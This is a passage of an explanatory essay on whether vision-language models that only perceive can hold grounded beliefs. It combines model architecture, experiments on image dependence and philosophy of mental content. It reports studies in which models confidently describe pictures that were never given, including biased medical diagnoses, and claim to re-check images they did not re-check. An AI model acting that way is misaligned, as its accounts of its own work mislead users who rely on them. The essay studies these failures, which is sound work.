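# Whether perception without motor action grounds belief in vision-language models

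## What is a perception-only model, and why is it a middle case?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes text and images, and often video, and produces text. People use these models to answer questions about photographs, charts and scanned forms. In the simplest case, the model is perception-only, meaning that it receives images, audio or video and replies in words but cannot move itself or change the scene. For example, it cannot turn the camera, pick up an object or move closer for a better look.

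A perception-only model is connected to the world in one direction. A camera records light from a real object, and the network's output depends on the recording, but that output doesn't affect the object unless a person reads it and acts on it. This puts the model between an animal, which both perceives things and acts on them, and a model trained only on text, which has at best an indirect link to things through what people wrote. Philosophers who doubted that a computer could mean anything by its words used to point out that nothing connected the words to the world. A perception-only model does have a connection, but because it runs only one way, there is a dispute about whether the model can believe anything about the things in its pictures.

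Suppose a photograph shows a red mug near the edge of a table, and the question is whether the mug is about to fall. Someone in the room would look, perhaps lean over to check how much of the base sticks out, and push the mug back. A text-only model gets only the question and must rely on general knowledge about mugs. A perception-only model also gets the photograph, and might reply that most of the base rests on the table, so the mug should stay put. That reply is right or wrong about this particular mug, but the model cannot lean over to check or push the mug back.

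### From photograph to answer

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, split the usual design into three parts. Write x for the photograph, q for the question and a for an answer:

V = E(x)
Z = P(V)
p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)])

E is the vision encoder, which turns an image into V, a list of vectors (a vector here is a long list of numbers). P is the projector, a small network that converts each of those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The term emb(q) is the question, with each word or word-piece replaced by the vector the language model stores for it. The square brackets join the two lists end to end, and f is the language model, which gives a probability for each possible answer.

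*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) describes a common setting in which the software shrinks and crops a picture to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into patches 14 pixels square. That gives a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches, each made up of 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels in three colours). If the mug fills a tenth of the picture's width, it is then about 22 pixels across, less than two patches, and the overhang that decides the question may be a couple of pixels inside one of them. Some newer systems can use more tokens, the units in which a language model takes its input, to represent a picture. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), on Google's family of open models, gives a choice of limits from 70 to 1,120 tokens per image.

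The encoder then mixes information between the patches. According to *ConvCue* (2026), each resulting vector still corresponds to a place in the image but may also carry context from elsewhere, so the vector for the patch at the mug's base can hold something about where the table ends. The vectors then go through the projector, which in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models also merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring vectors into one, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors sit in the language model's context like the vector of any other token. The language model predicts which token is likely to come next, adds one to the sequence, and repeats until the answer is complete.

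The language model processes patch vectors alongside word vectors, but the two start out very different. Lee and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the average image vector and the average text vector inside GLM-5.2, a text-only language model to which they had attached an encoder. It was 0.02 where the vectors enter, which means they point in unrelated directions, and 0.91 by layer 77, where 1 would mean the same direction. They argue that the recognising nevertheless happens mostly before the language model. A simple classifier reading only the projector's output could already tell object patches from background patches with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the language model's 78 layers together added at most 0.03. On this account, the encoder and projector largely identify the mug, and the language model finds the word for it. The evidence comes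 mainly from one model, and telling an object from its background is much easier than telling a safe mug from a precarious one.

Some recent designs have no separate encoder. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) compares a conventional encoder of roughly 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) with a light front end adapted from a Gemma 4 model, keeping the pixels and the number of visual tokens the same. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) describes a broader trend toward passing text, pixel patches and sound through one network from the start. This changes little for the question about belief, because the model still takes in a recording of a scene and produces words.

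Audio and video reach the language model in the same way. Gemma 4's audio encoder processes sound in slices of 40 milliseconds, and the language model takes in the resulting vectors directly. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes a related model that produces vectors for search instead of text. That model typically samples video at one frame a second, treats each frame as a still image, and puts the time in front of it as ordinary text. Qwen3-VL also marks time with written timestamps. A mug that slips off a table 75 centimetres high reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so at one frame a second the whole fall can happen between two frames. The model would then have to infer the fall from a mug on the table followed by pieces on the floor.

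### How training ties pictures to words

Developers usually train the vision encoder first, on pictures with captions. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes the basic training task, which is to predict whether an image and a text belong together. In learning to do this, the network comes to place matching pictures and texts near each other in one vector space.

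This exercise does not push a model to learn spatial relations, such as a mug being "near the edge". *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)*, by the cognitive scientist Trott, discusses a test called What'sUp, which showed models pictures such as a mug under a table and asked them to choose between captions placing the mug on, under, to the left of or to the right of it. The best model chose correctly 47.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing, while people got essentially everything right. The models were small and are now old, so the score is weak evidence about current systems, but the explanation for it is less dated. Only about 0.2% of the captions in the training data contained such prepositions, and a model can nearly always pick the right caption in training by noticing which objects are present, whatever their arrangement.

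Developers then join the encoder to a language model and train on images and text together, a stage called image-text pretraining. The Qwen team first trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens of captions and similar material, with everything else frozen. It then trained all the parts together on about a trillion tokens of web pages with pictures, questions about images, some video and plain text, followed by two further rounds with longer inputs. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains that only the input stage differs from a text-only model, and the network still learns by predicting the next token. This stage therefore rewards the model for continuing the text beside a picture, and rewards truth about the picture only as far as that text is true. Much of the text is also second-hand, because the Qwen team had an earlier vision-language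 model rewrite the captions in its collection to make them fuller.

Instruction tuning then teaches the model to respond to requests. For example, *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) reports that the recipe for LLaVA-1.5, an influential open model from 2023, trains the projector alone on 558,000 image-text pairs, then the projector and language model together on 665,000 examples of instructions with answers. The last stage is preference tuning, which rewards the answers people or automatic graders prefer, including true ones. Lee and colleagues used an unusually explicit version in their experiment. They turned 16,384 mathematics problems into images, so the model had to read the picture to solve them. They gave half of the reward for a correct final answer, as judged by another language model, a quarter for the right format and a quarter for showing some reasoning.

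The same experiment suggests that a text-only model can gain some sight, and so become a perception-only model, by training relatively few new parameters and leaving the language model unchanged. Lee and colleagues kept GLM-5.2's 743 billion parameters fixed and trained only the projector, which has about 50 million, less than a hundredth of one per cent as many. On the spatial-relation questions in BLINK, a set of visual perception tests, the resulting model scored 24.4 points higher with the picture than without it. The picture added 4.1 points on locating objects, but lowered the score on comparing how reflective two surfaces are.

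### Content, grounding and belief

A state's content is what it represents as being the case, which allows the state to be true or false. If a state inside the network has the content that the mug overhangs the edge, that state is false when the mug is well clear of the edge. Many things that nobody thinks have minds also have content, at least in a loose sense. For example, a fuel gauge can read "empty" when the tank is half full.

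Grounding is whatever connects a system's words or internal states to the things they are about. Stevan Harnad gave the classic statement of the problem in 1990, and Coelho Mollo and Millière retell it. Someone who knows no language has to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more words. Whether a camera would solve the problem depends on which kind of grounding is meant, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five, including sensorimotor and referential grounding. Sensorimotor grounding links a word's representation to representations of sights, sounds or movements inside the system. Referential grounding links a representation to the thing in the world that it represents. A model trained on captioned fantasy art would have sensorimotor grounding for "dragon", because it would connect the word to many visual patterns, but it would lack referential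 grounding, because dragons don't exist. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard referential grounding as the kind that matters for meaning, and they hold that adding images is neither necessary nor sufficient for it, which implies that a photograph alone would not make the model's word "mug" refer to the mug.

A belief needs more than content. It is a state that takes something to be true, can be mistaken, and plays a part in its owner's reasoning and in guiding what its owner does. The person in the room who believes that the mug is about to fall reaches for it, and would have to explain herself if she did not. The fuel gauge neither reasons nor acts. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a system like this can have grounded states, and they doubt that such states would be enough for understanding or other mental capacities. A perception-only model falls between the gauge and the person. It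 draws conclusions in words from what the photograph shows, but it uses them only to produce more words, and theories of belief differ on whether that is enough.

### Entering language and leaving it

The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars introduced terms that describe exactly what such a model lacks. In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), he compares a language to a game with positions and moves. A person occupies a position by thinking, judging or asserting that something is so, and makes a move by inferring one such thing from another. In a language entry transition, a person enters the game from outside, coming to occupy a position without having moved there from another one. For example, light from an orange pencil strikes Jacques's retina, and he says that the pencil is orange. If he then infers that its colour lies between red and yellow, he makes an ordinary move. A language departure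 transition goes from a position in the game to something outside it, as when Jacques says to himself that he must raise his hand and then raises it.

Both are learned, and Sellars did not require the learner to know any rules. He argued that if learning a language meant learning to obey its rules, the learner would first need another language in which to understand them, and so on without end. He thought a creature could learn the patterns through reinforcement and still behave as it does because of the system they belong to. So a network is not excluded from the game just because it acquired its habits through training, without consulting a rule.

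Sellars thought departures, the moves from language to action, were important because we can infer "Nearby is fire" from "Here is smoke", but the inference "doesn't get us from the smoke to the fire". For thought to guide action, language must contain action words that connect with what it says about the facts, as in "Going yonder is going to fire", and these must eventually lead to what he called basic actions, motions of the agent's own body. A perception-only model has plenty of action words. It can go from "The mug overhangs the edge" to "A knock would send it over" to "Someone should move it back", but each step leads only to another sentence, because the model has no basic actions to perform. Sellars was describing the language that people use, however, and he did not say what to make of a speaker that lacks only the departures.

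Gauker (2025), in a chapter on Sellars and Donald Davidson, objects that Sellars never clearly explains what these moves and transitions are. This matters here because, if any learned passage from a stimulus to a sentence counts as an entry, a vision-language model makes entries constantly. Sellars added that the observation sentences he had in mind mean the thing that prompted them, but it is disputed whether the model's "mug" means the mug or a pattern of pixels.

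Hilary Putnam applied the distinction to machines in the first chapter of *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He imagines a computer that converses well enough to pass for a person in Alan Turing's imitation game, but has no sense organs or limbs. It can talk about apples but could not recognise one. Two such machines, he remarks, could go on fooling each other even if the rest of the world disappeared. People have "language entry rules" that take them from experiences of apples to saying "I see an apple", and "language exit rules" that take them from decisions expressed in words, such as a decision to buy apples, to actions other than speaking. ("Exit" has since become the usual word for what Sellars called departure.) Since the machine lacks "either language entry rules or language exit rules", Putnam concludes that we have no reason to regard its conversation as more than "syntactic play".

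Putnam's "either ... or" has two readings. He may mean that the machine is cut off from the world because it lacks both entry and exit rules, or that lacking one kind is enough. The difference doesn't matter for his own example, since the machine has neither, and his argument supports only the first, weaker claim. His complaint that the machines would chatter on if the world vanished is mostly about missing entry rules. A text-only model without tools is close to the machine he describes. A dog can perceive the mug and knock it off the table, but has no language. The perception-only model has entry rules without exit rules, so Putnam's passage does not apply to it on the weaker reading, while on the stronger reading its remarks about the mug are syntactic play however well it perceives the mug. A defender of the stronger reading would also have to explain what to say about a person who is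 completely paralysed but can still see and think about the mug. Such a person has usually acted in the past, which may or may not make the difference.

Some models still only perceive, such as the one described in *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026), which accepts text, images, audio and video and outputs only text. In *Exploring Spatial Schema Intuitions in Large Language and Vision Models*, Wicke and Wachowiak (2024) wrote that neither language models nor vision-language models connect "perception to action directly". That described how people mostly ran the models then, but many products of 2026 do more. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-VL partly on recordings of software agents working through graphical interfaces, so that it could operate a computer as well as describe a screen. Further training can turn a vision-language model into a vision-language-action model, which outputs robot movements.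 "Perception-only" therefore describes a way of building and running a model. A network that can operate a computer does so by producing output that a separate program carries out as clicks and keystrokes. If that program is switched off, the same network, with the same parameters, can still tell its user that the mug is too close to the edge, but it can't act on what it sees.

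## Does the model's answer depend on the scene, or only on what it knows from text?

When a model answers a question about a photo of a mug, the mug is among the causes of the answer. Light reflects off the mug into a camera, whose sensor turns the light into numbers stored as a file. The encoder, projector and language model then process the file to produce the answer.

Causal contact also requires that a different scene would have produced a different state. If someone had pushed the mug back from the edge before taking the picture, the light, the file and the vectors would all have been different. The answer might have been the same, because the model also has a text prior, which is what it would answer from its knowledge of language alone. Most mugs in photographs are in no danger of falling, so "No, it should stay put" is a good guess even for a model that has received no picture. In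 the notation used earlier, if swapping the photograph x for any other leaves the probabilities p(a | x, q) unchanged, the mug affects the vectors but not the answer.

### Photographs and testimony

A user could also tell the model about the mug in words. In his 1984 essay "Transparent Pictures", the philosopher Kendall Walton explained why a description connects us to a thing differently than a photograph does. He imagined an explorer who comes back from the jungle with pictures of a dinosaur. Sketches would show what the explorer believed he saw, so a hallucinated dinosaur would appear in them as a real one would. Photographs would show a dinosaur only if one had been in front of the camera, whatever the explorer believed. Walton concluded that people literally see things through photographs, but not through sketches or written descriptions.

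A perception-only model that receives a photograph of the mug has an advantage over a text-only model whose user types "there is a mug near the edge", because the typed sentence depends on what the user noticed and what she took the object to be. If she mistakes a pencil pot for a mug, her sentence is false, but the photograph still shows a pencil pot. The perception-only model's answer still depends partly on people's beliefs, however, because the model learned which words go with which pictures from captions that those beliefs shaped. If caption writers usually called pencil pots mugs, the model would probably do so too.

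Walton also considered a machine that detects light from a scene and prints a description, so that nobody's beliefs come between the scene and the words. He still denied that reading the printout is seeing, partly because of the mistakes it would cause. Someone reading a smudged printout may take "house" for "hearse", whereas someone looking at a house in poor light may take it for a barn. This suggests that a model's mistakes can help show where its answers come from. Taking a pencil pot for a mug is the sort of mistake that comes from looking, but reporting four legs on a five-legged animal, because animals of that kind have four, is a mistake that comes from general knowledge.

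*Seeing Is Not Reasoning* tests eight openly released models on nine sets of questions about images, and it comes close to comparing photographs with testimony. In roughly a third of the combinations of model and question set, the model did as well or better when a short caption replaced the image. Those answers may still have depended on the image indirectly, since a useful caption has to come from somebody or something that inspected it. But the result suggests that many of the questions can be answered from a sentence of testimony, even though a caption would rarely mention details such as how far a mug's base sticks out over the edge of a table.

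### Contact during training and contact now

During training, pictures and captions of many mugs adjust a model's parameters, which gives it general knowledge of mugs. When a user later asks a question about a photograph of one mug, the photograph determines some of the vectors the model processes. Training can make the answer a good one about mugs in general, but the answer can depend on this particular mug only through the photograph. Removing the photograph is an intervention, meaning that someone sets a value from outside instead of observing it. This removes the model's contact with the mug at question time and leaves the effects of training unchanged.

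A live camera can also connect the model's answer to the present scene in a way that a stored photograph cannot. Suppose the user photographs the mug on Monday and it falls on Tuesday. On Wednesday the model would still answer that the mug should stay put, because its answer depends on the mug as it was on Monday. If a live camera sends a new frame with each question, the answer can depend on where the mug is now. The network can be the same in both cases, and the pixels may not show whether a frame is old. So whether a model has contact with the present depends on the equipment around it, just as its ability to act does.

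A live camera can still miss part of the scene. Hasan and Hoang (2026) point out that a camera records one instant from one position, and that vision-language models take in the world the same way, whereas people look at objects from several positions over time. A fixed camera directly above the mug might never show the overhang.

The model also has to use the newer picture. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues studied models that write something like "let me check the figure again" while reasoning. They let a model reason about one image, replaced it with a similar-looking image that had a different meaning, and tested whether the model detected the change, using 800 pairs of images. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) sums up their finding as models claiming to re-examine images without doing so. If that holds for live video, a model could keep relying on its earlier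 statement that a mug was safe after the camera had shown the mug move.

### Leaving the picture out

One way to test this is to change the scene, keep the question the same word for word, and see whether the answer changes as it should. The wording has to stay fixed because changing it, for example by having a user insist that the mug is safe, can change the answer by itself. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) adds a second condition, that the answer should stay the same when the change in the scene doesn't affect the truth. A model that switched its answer at random with every new picture would fail this condition even though it was sensitive to pictures.

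In practice, researchers change the image file rather than the room. This is a reasonable shortcut because the camera already makes the file vary with the room, but the experiments therefore test only whether the model's answer depends on the file.

The crudest way to test whether a model's answer depends on the picture is to provide no picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions that presuppose a picture, such as one asking what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray, and sent them to models without any images. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models tested confidently described details of the nonexistent pictures more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of a kind evaluators often use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical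 images, its diagnoses leaned towards serious conditions such as melanoma and heart attack. Because there were no images, all these answers depended only on what the models had learned in training and the wording of the questions.

They also ran four leading models through six standard benchmarks with and without the pictures or videos. Without them, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and they kept the most on medical benchmarks. In another experiment, the researchers trained a small text-only model on a large set of questions and answers about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same collection, this model beat the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since it had no X-rays, it must have inferred many of the answers from the wording of the questions and the choice of options.

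These results don't show that the models use pictures only 20% to 30% of the time. First, guessing inflates the share of their score that they keep without the picture. On a test with four options, guessing alone scores 25%, which is a third of a score of 75%. More basically, the experiments measure what a model can do without the picture, not what it does with one. Someone who knows that London buses are red can say what colour a London bus is with her eyes shut, but she would notice a blue one with her eyes open. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* similarly criticizes earlier medical tests for not establishing whether an ordinary correct answer causally depended on the image.

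Another result from Asadi and colleagues is more informative, and it favours the models. They took MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of 1,730 university-level questions with images, and discarded every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without the image, which left 428. With the images restored, the three models answered between 67.1% and 72.8% of these correctly. Lucky guesses can explain only part of this improvement from zero, so on most of these questions the answer depended on the image.

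The same procedure gave a very different result for MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images. It left only 240 of the 1,042 questions, and the models scored between 15.4% and 23.2% on them with the images. Guessing among five options would give 20%. The procedure may have left the hardest questions, but these scores give no evidence that the models got any useful information from the images.

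### Removing part of the picture

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models, mainly on 300 yes-or-no questions from the POPE benchmark, which ask whether a picture contains some object, such as a baseball glove. They first deleted image vectors at random just before they reached the language model. Deleting three quarters of them lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and the smallest Qwen3-VL model by only about 3%.

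That result is weaker evidence against the models than it sounds, because the encoder has already mixed information between patches, as the researchers note, and the remaining vectors may carry much of what the deleted ones held. So they also blacked out three quarters of the picture itself. Accuracy across the seven models fell from 0.94–0.98 to 0.76–0.81. With a completely black picture, it fell to about 0.50, or chance level, for six of the models.

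Those six models were probably not guessing. The supplement to *Seeing without Looking* breaks down the answers for a version of the test that also allowed "unknown". Six of the seven models answered "no" to nearly every question about the black picture, though one of the six chose "unknown" about a tenth of the time. "No" is the right answer to whether a black rectangle contains a baseball glove, but the models scored 0.50 because the marking used the correct answers for the original pictures. On this kind of question, then, the answers followed what the picture showed, even when it was entirely black.

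When the researchers asked for a description instead, the result reversed. Qwen3-VL-8B mentioned at least one object that was not there in 32.8% of its descriptions of ordinary pictures and 95.5% of its descriptions of black ones. The researchers warn that the automatic scoring may have produced some of the extreme figures in this test, but the contrast suggests that asking a model to describe a picture pushes it to produce objects in a way that a yes-or-no question doesn't.

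Lan and colleagues then changed only the object in question, blacking out its exact shape in 117 pictures that contained it. The models still answered that the object was there in 67% to 94% of cases. In the hardest version, an image editor replaced the object with something unrelated, so the correct answer became "no". Six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. Their answers depended on the scene, but partly on the object's surroundings rather than the object itself. For example, a baseball player on a field makes a glove likely, and the models answered accordingly.

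A yes-or-no answer can also hide a change underneath. The researchers measured the margin between the two answers:

margin = log p(yes) − log p(no)

A positive margin means that the model answers "yes". On 149 pictures that contained the object, the margin averaged 4.56 before any editing, or odds of about 96 to 1 in favour of "yes". It fell to 2.20 (9 to 1) when the object was blacked out, to 1.05 (about 3 to 1) when the object was swapped, and to slightly below zero when the whole picture was black. Replacing the object therefore removes most of the model's support for "yes", often without changing the answer. Looking only at answers underestimates how much the picture affects the model, but the user benefits less from that effect than the probabilities alone suggest.

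### Pictures that contradict common knowledge

In most of these tests, the picture usually agrees with the text prior. For *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made pictures that contradict it. They gave pumas a fifth leg and the three-striped Adidas logo a fourth stripe, added a row to a chessboard or removed one, and had people check every picture. They then asked five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

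On unaltered pictures, all five models scored 100%. On the main test set of 1,392 images, they averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched what common knowledge would suggest. On animals with an extra leg, they averaged 2.12%. The task is not trivial for people working under a time limit, but they scored between about 45% and 96%, much better than the models.

Poor counting can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14% when the background was removed from around the altered object. The familiar background seems to have prompted the usual answer. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points.

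One defence of the models is that animals with an extra leg are so rare that a careful observer should doubt her own eyes before she believes in a five-legged puma. A simple classifier reading the output of vision encoders counted the legs with 95.26% accuracy. Evidence that reliable favours "five" over "four" by about 20 to 1, so "five" would be the more probable answer only if more than about one animal picture in twenty showed an extra leg. On this view, a model that answers "four" is correctly weighing weak visual evidence against strong background knowledge.

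I don't think this defence works for most of the results. The people in the study knew how many legs pumas have and still did better. The models also averaged only 22.44% on grids that the researchers invented, in which one cell broke the pattern of its neighbours, though no fact about the world makes such a cell unlikely. The question was also how many legs the animal in the picture has, and a model that treats the picture as weak evidence could look at the legs more carefully before answering. Asking the models to double-check their answers, or to rely only on details in the image, barely helped.

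Optical illusions show the same pattern. The models could name each classic illusion and give its standard answer, for example that two circles that appear to differ in size are the same size. When the researchers altered the drawings so that the circles did differ, accuracy fell to 23.74%. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* repeated this kind of test on more recent models and found that many kept the same response when the drawing changed.

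### What the encoder holds and the answer leaves out

The leg-counting classifier suggests that information about the fifth leg was available inside the system but didn't affect the answer. This is evidence only about openly available encoders, because outsiders can't inspect the ones inside o3 or Gemini. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) examined the same gap more thoroughly in *Hidden in plain sight*. They compared the answers that vision-language models gave in words with answers read directly from the vectors of their vision encoders, without the language model.

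For example, one task shows two photographs of the same scene in different light or from different viewpoints, with a dot in the first photograph and four dots in the second, and asks which of the four marks the same spot. To read the encoder directly, the researchers compared the vector at the first dot with the vectors at the other four and chose the most similar. They also ran the whole model with a blank picture. These are the accuracies for an encoder called DINOv2:

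| Task | Encoder read directly | Whole model | Whole model, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same spot in two photographs | 0.819 | 0.170 | 0.251 |
| Match the same part of two different objects | 0.536 | 0.225 | 0.298 |
| Match parts with the same function | 0.411 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| Choose the nearer of two objects | 0.887 | 0.653 | 0.597 |
| Choose the picture in the same art style | 0.675 | 0.530 | 0.446 |
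| Find the different object among several | 0.598 | 0.315 | 0.311 |

On four of the six tasks, the whole model did little or no better with the picture than without it. The vectors still held the visual information through most of the language model's layers, so the projector had not lost it. The project page for *Hidden in plain sight* reports that further training the language model recovered more of the accuracy than further training the encoder or projector.

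The comparison is somewhat unfair to the whole model, because the researchers knew which patches to compare, while the model first had to interpret the question and find the dots. For judging distance, the researchers also trained a small network on top of the encoder. The language model in these systems, Vicuña, dates from 2023. Three other models (InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL) showed the same drop, but they are also old now.

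Later work suggests that the gap persists. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found that models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families encode the right evidence but under-use it, and that highlighting the relevant part of the image improved accuracy without any training. However, *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) found that the language model could largely make up for the loss when the vectors from the encoder were weakened. So the language model can use visual information well in some tasks and leave it unused in others.

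*Mirage Probes* (2026) reports that when a model describes a missing image, its internal states show a recognisable pattern. This matters for the question about belief because a state inside the model can depend on the scene even when the answer doesn't. Whether that dependence makes the state about the scene is a further question.

### Why training leaves the picture optional

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the missing dependence to the way developers train these models. Training lowers a loss, which is the average of −log p(a | x, q) over the training examples, so a model does well if it gives a high probability to the answer in the data. Write A, V and Q for the answer, image and question in a randomly chosen example. The lowest possible loss for a model that uses the image is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty that remains about the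 answer once the question and the image are known. For a model that makes no use of the image, the lowest possible loss is H(A | Q). The price of leaving the image unused is the difference:

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the information that the image adds about the answer for someone who already has the question.

Suppose that nine in ten of the training pictures paired with the question "Is the mug about to fall?" show a safe mug, and that the picture always shows the answer. A model that ignores the picture and always gives "no" a probability of 0.9 has a loss only 0.33 higher than a perfect model's. If the model's probability of "no" matches the share of safe mugs, the difference is 0.06 when 99 in 100 are safe and 0.69 when half are. Ignoring the picture therefore raises the training loss least when exceptions are rare, which would help to explain the results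 with five-legged animals.

The researchers add that ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched pictures, so the loss doesn't discourage a model from answering as though it had the right one. They therefore trained on each question four times, with the correct picture, a black picture, a wrong picture of the same kind and a wrong picture of a different kind. The target was to decline in the last three cases. An earlier stage trained the projector to match questions with the right pictures. They applied both stages to ten base models in 15 runs.

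On 1,000 new questions, the share of unsupported answers about black or wrong pictures fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. Most of the remaining unsupported answers were about wrong pictures of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray. However, the models also sometimes declined to answer about correct pictures, in 3.5% to 25.0% of cases across four runs with one model. Another language model marked the answers, though the researchers checked its marking against 420 human labels.

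None of this training involved movement, yet it shows that a perception-only model can learn to make its answer depend on whether it has the right picture. The tendency to answer without a picture is therefore not simply a result of having no body. But learning to decline to answer is easier than learning to notice a fifth leg, and these results don't show that the same training would help with that.

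### Which questions have the dependence

How much the picture matters varies with the subject. Across ten kinds of image, from pathology slides to documents and video frames, Ahmed and colleagues found that having the picture raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points. *MathSight* (2026), a benchmark of university mathematics problems with diagrams, found that the image contributed less as the problems got harder, and that Qwen3-VL without images outscored GPT-5. Presumably the text of a hard problem already states most of what a solver needs.

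The model's answer depends most on the scene when the question is about which ordinary objects are present, or when the text leaves the answer open, as in the MMMU-Pro questions that models could not answer without the image. It depends much less on the scene when the question is about an unusual detail of a familiar thing. Models also did poorly on some specialist images and on exact matching between pictures, though the evidence on matching comes from older models.

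Some of these failures have become less common. LLaVA-1.5, from 2023, still reported the missing object in 63% of the edited pictures that Lan and colleagues used, while the three Qwen3-VL models, from 2025, did so in 27% to 35%. The smallest Qwen model did best. There was less progress on pictures that contradict common knowledge, where Vo and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Grok-4 did similarly badly. When the picture was missing, Asadi and colleagues found that newer versions of a model sometimes invented descriptions more often than older ones. None of these three studies tested a model released in 2026, so current systems may do better.

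Whether the mug is about to fall is one of the harder questions. Models can fairly reliably tell from a picture whether it contains a mug, but the answer here depends on a small overhang that most pictures of mugs lack. "No, it should stay put" will usually be right even if the model ignores the picture. A single correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model's answer depends on this mug. A user could learn more by photographing the mug twice, once hanging over the edge and once pushed well back, and asking the same question each time.

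## Does being caused by a thing make a state about that thing?

When a photograph of a mug leads a model to produce the word "mug", a pattern in the network's vectors, here called the mug state, links the two. Mugs cause this state through photographs, but drawings of mugs and some pencil pots also cause it, as would a computer-generated picture of a mug that never existed. Even when the cause is an ordinary mug, the causal chain also includes the light, the image file and the patch vectors. If the state is about mugs, something has to explain why it isn't about one of its other causes.

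A state can't be about everything that causes it, because then it could never be wrong. Suppose a pencil pot in poor light puts a vision-language model into the state that mugs usually cause. If the state were about all its causes, it would be about things that are either mugs or pencil pots, so it would be true of the pencil pot. The same reasoning would make every apparent mistake correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and it is serious because a state has content only if it can be false.

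The American philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of information, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), makes the difficulty precise. Leaving aside what the receiver already knows, a signal r carries the information that something is F only if

P(F | r) = 1

If 95 of every 100 pictures that put a model into its mug state show mugs and the other 5 show pencil pots, the probability of a mug given the state is 0.95. Carrying information in the strict sense requires a probability of 1, so the state doesn't carry the information that there is a mug. It does carry the information that there is a mug or a pencil pot. Information in this sense is always true, so it can't explain error on its own.

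In the 2023 preprint of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that resemblance is enough for reference, because mappings between the layouts of two things are trivially easy to find. Ten mugs lined up by height match ten cities lined up by population, but the mugs aren't about the cities. They hold this view even though they review evidence that the internal layout of language models mirrors the layout of some things in the world. For example, after researchers gave GPT-3 a few colour names with the codes for mixing them from red, green and blue light, it did well at producing codes for other colour names.

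### Learning, users, producers and tasks

Dretske first answered by treating the learning period as special. While a child is learning the word "mug", her teacher shows her real mugs in good light, so her internal state carries the information that a mug is present. Later a pencil pot can cause the same state, and then the state is wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that there is no clear moment when learning stops, and that a pencil pot would have caused the same state during the lessons too if she had seen one. Dretske's answer works even less well for vision-language models, since their training captions contain mistakes from the start.

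In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske relied on functions instead. Suppose a child has an internal state that occurs when steam rises from a mug. Hot mugs hurt, so she learns to pull her hand back when the state occurs. Learning gave the state control over this movement because the state indicated heat, and on Dretske's account this gives it the function of indicating heat. If the steam is actually vapour from dry ice, the state fails at its function and so misrepresents the mug as hot.

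Dretske's examples involve bodily movement, but his account requires only an output that learning connects to an internal state because of what the state indicates. Saying "mug" could be such an output. A harder issue is where a model's functions come from. Dretske distinguished functions that people assign to an instrument, such as a fuel gauge, from functions that a creature's own learning creates. A trained network has features of both. Its developers choose what to reward, but they don't choose which internal states come to indicate mugs, and they usually don't know which ones do.

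In "Biosemantics" (1989), Ruth Millikan explains what a state is about by looking at what uses it rather than what causes it. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers take cover. Taking cover has helped beavers only when there was danger, so on Millikan's account the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms. The beavers respond to the slap by moving, but the user of a state can also be another part of the same system, and its job need not be movement. In a vision-language model, the later layers use the mug state to produce words, and what the state is about depends on what had to be true for those words to succeed in training. That condition was that "mug" came next if success meant continuing a caption, or that there was a mug if success meant answering truly.

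Karen Neander, in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), returned to causes, but counted only those that a perceptual system has the function of responding to. Her main example is the toad, which will snap at a strip of cardboard moving lengthwise like a worm. Neander argued that the toad's state means something like a small, long thing moving lengthwise, because that is what its visual system evolved to detect. On this view the toad has seen the cardboard correctly, whereas if the user of the state fixes its content, the state means food and the cardboard makes it false. Neander also had an answer to the problem of which cause in the chain a state is about. The visual system responds to the object by responding to the image on the retina, and not the other way round, so the content is the object.

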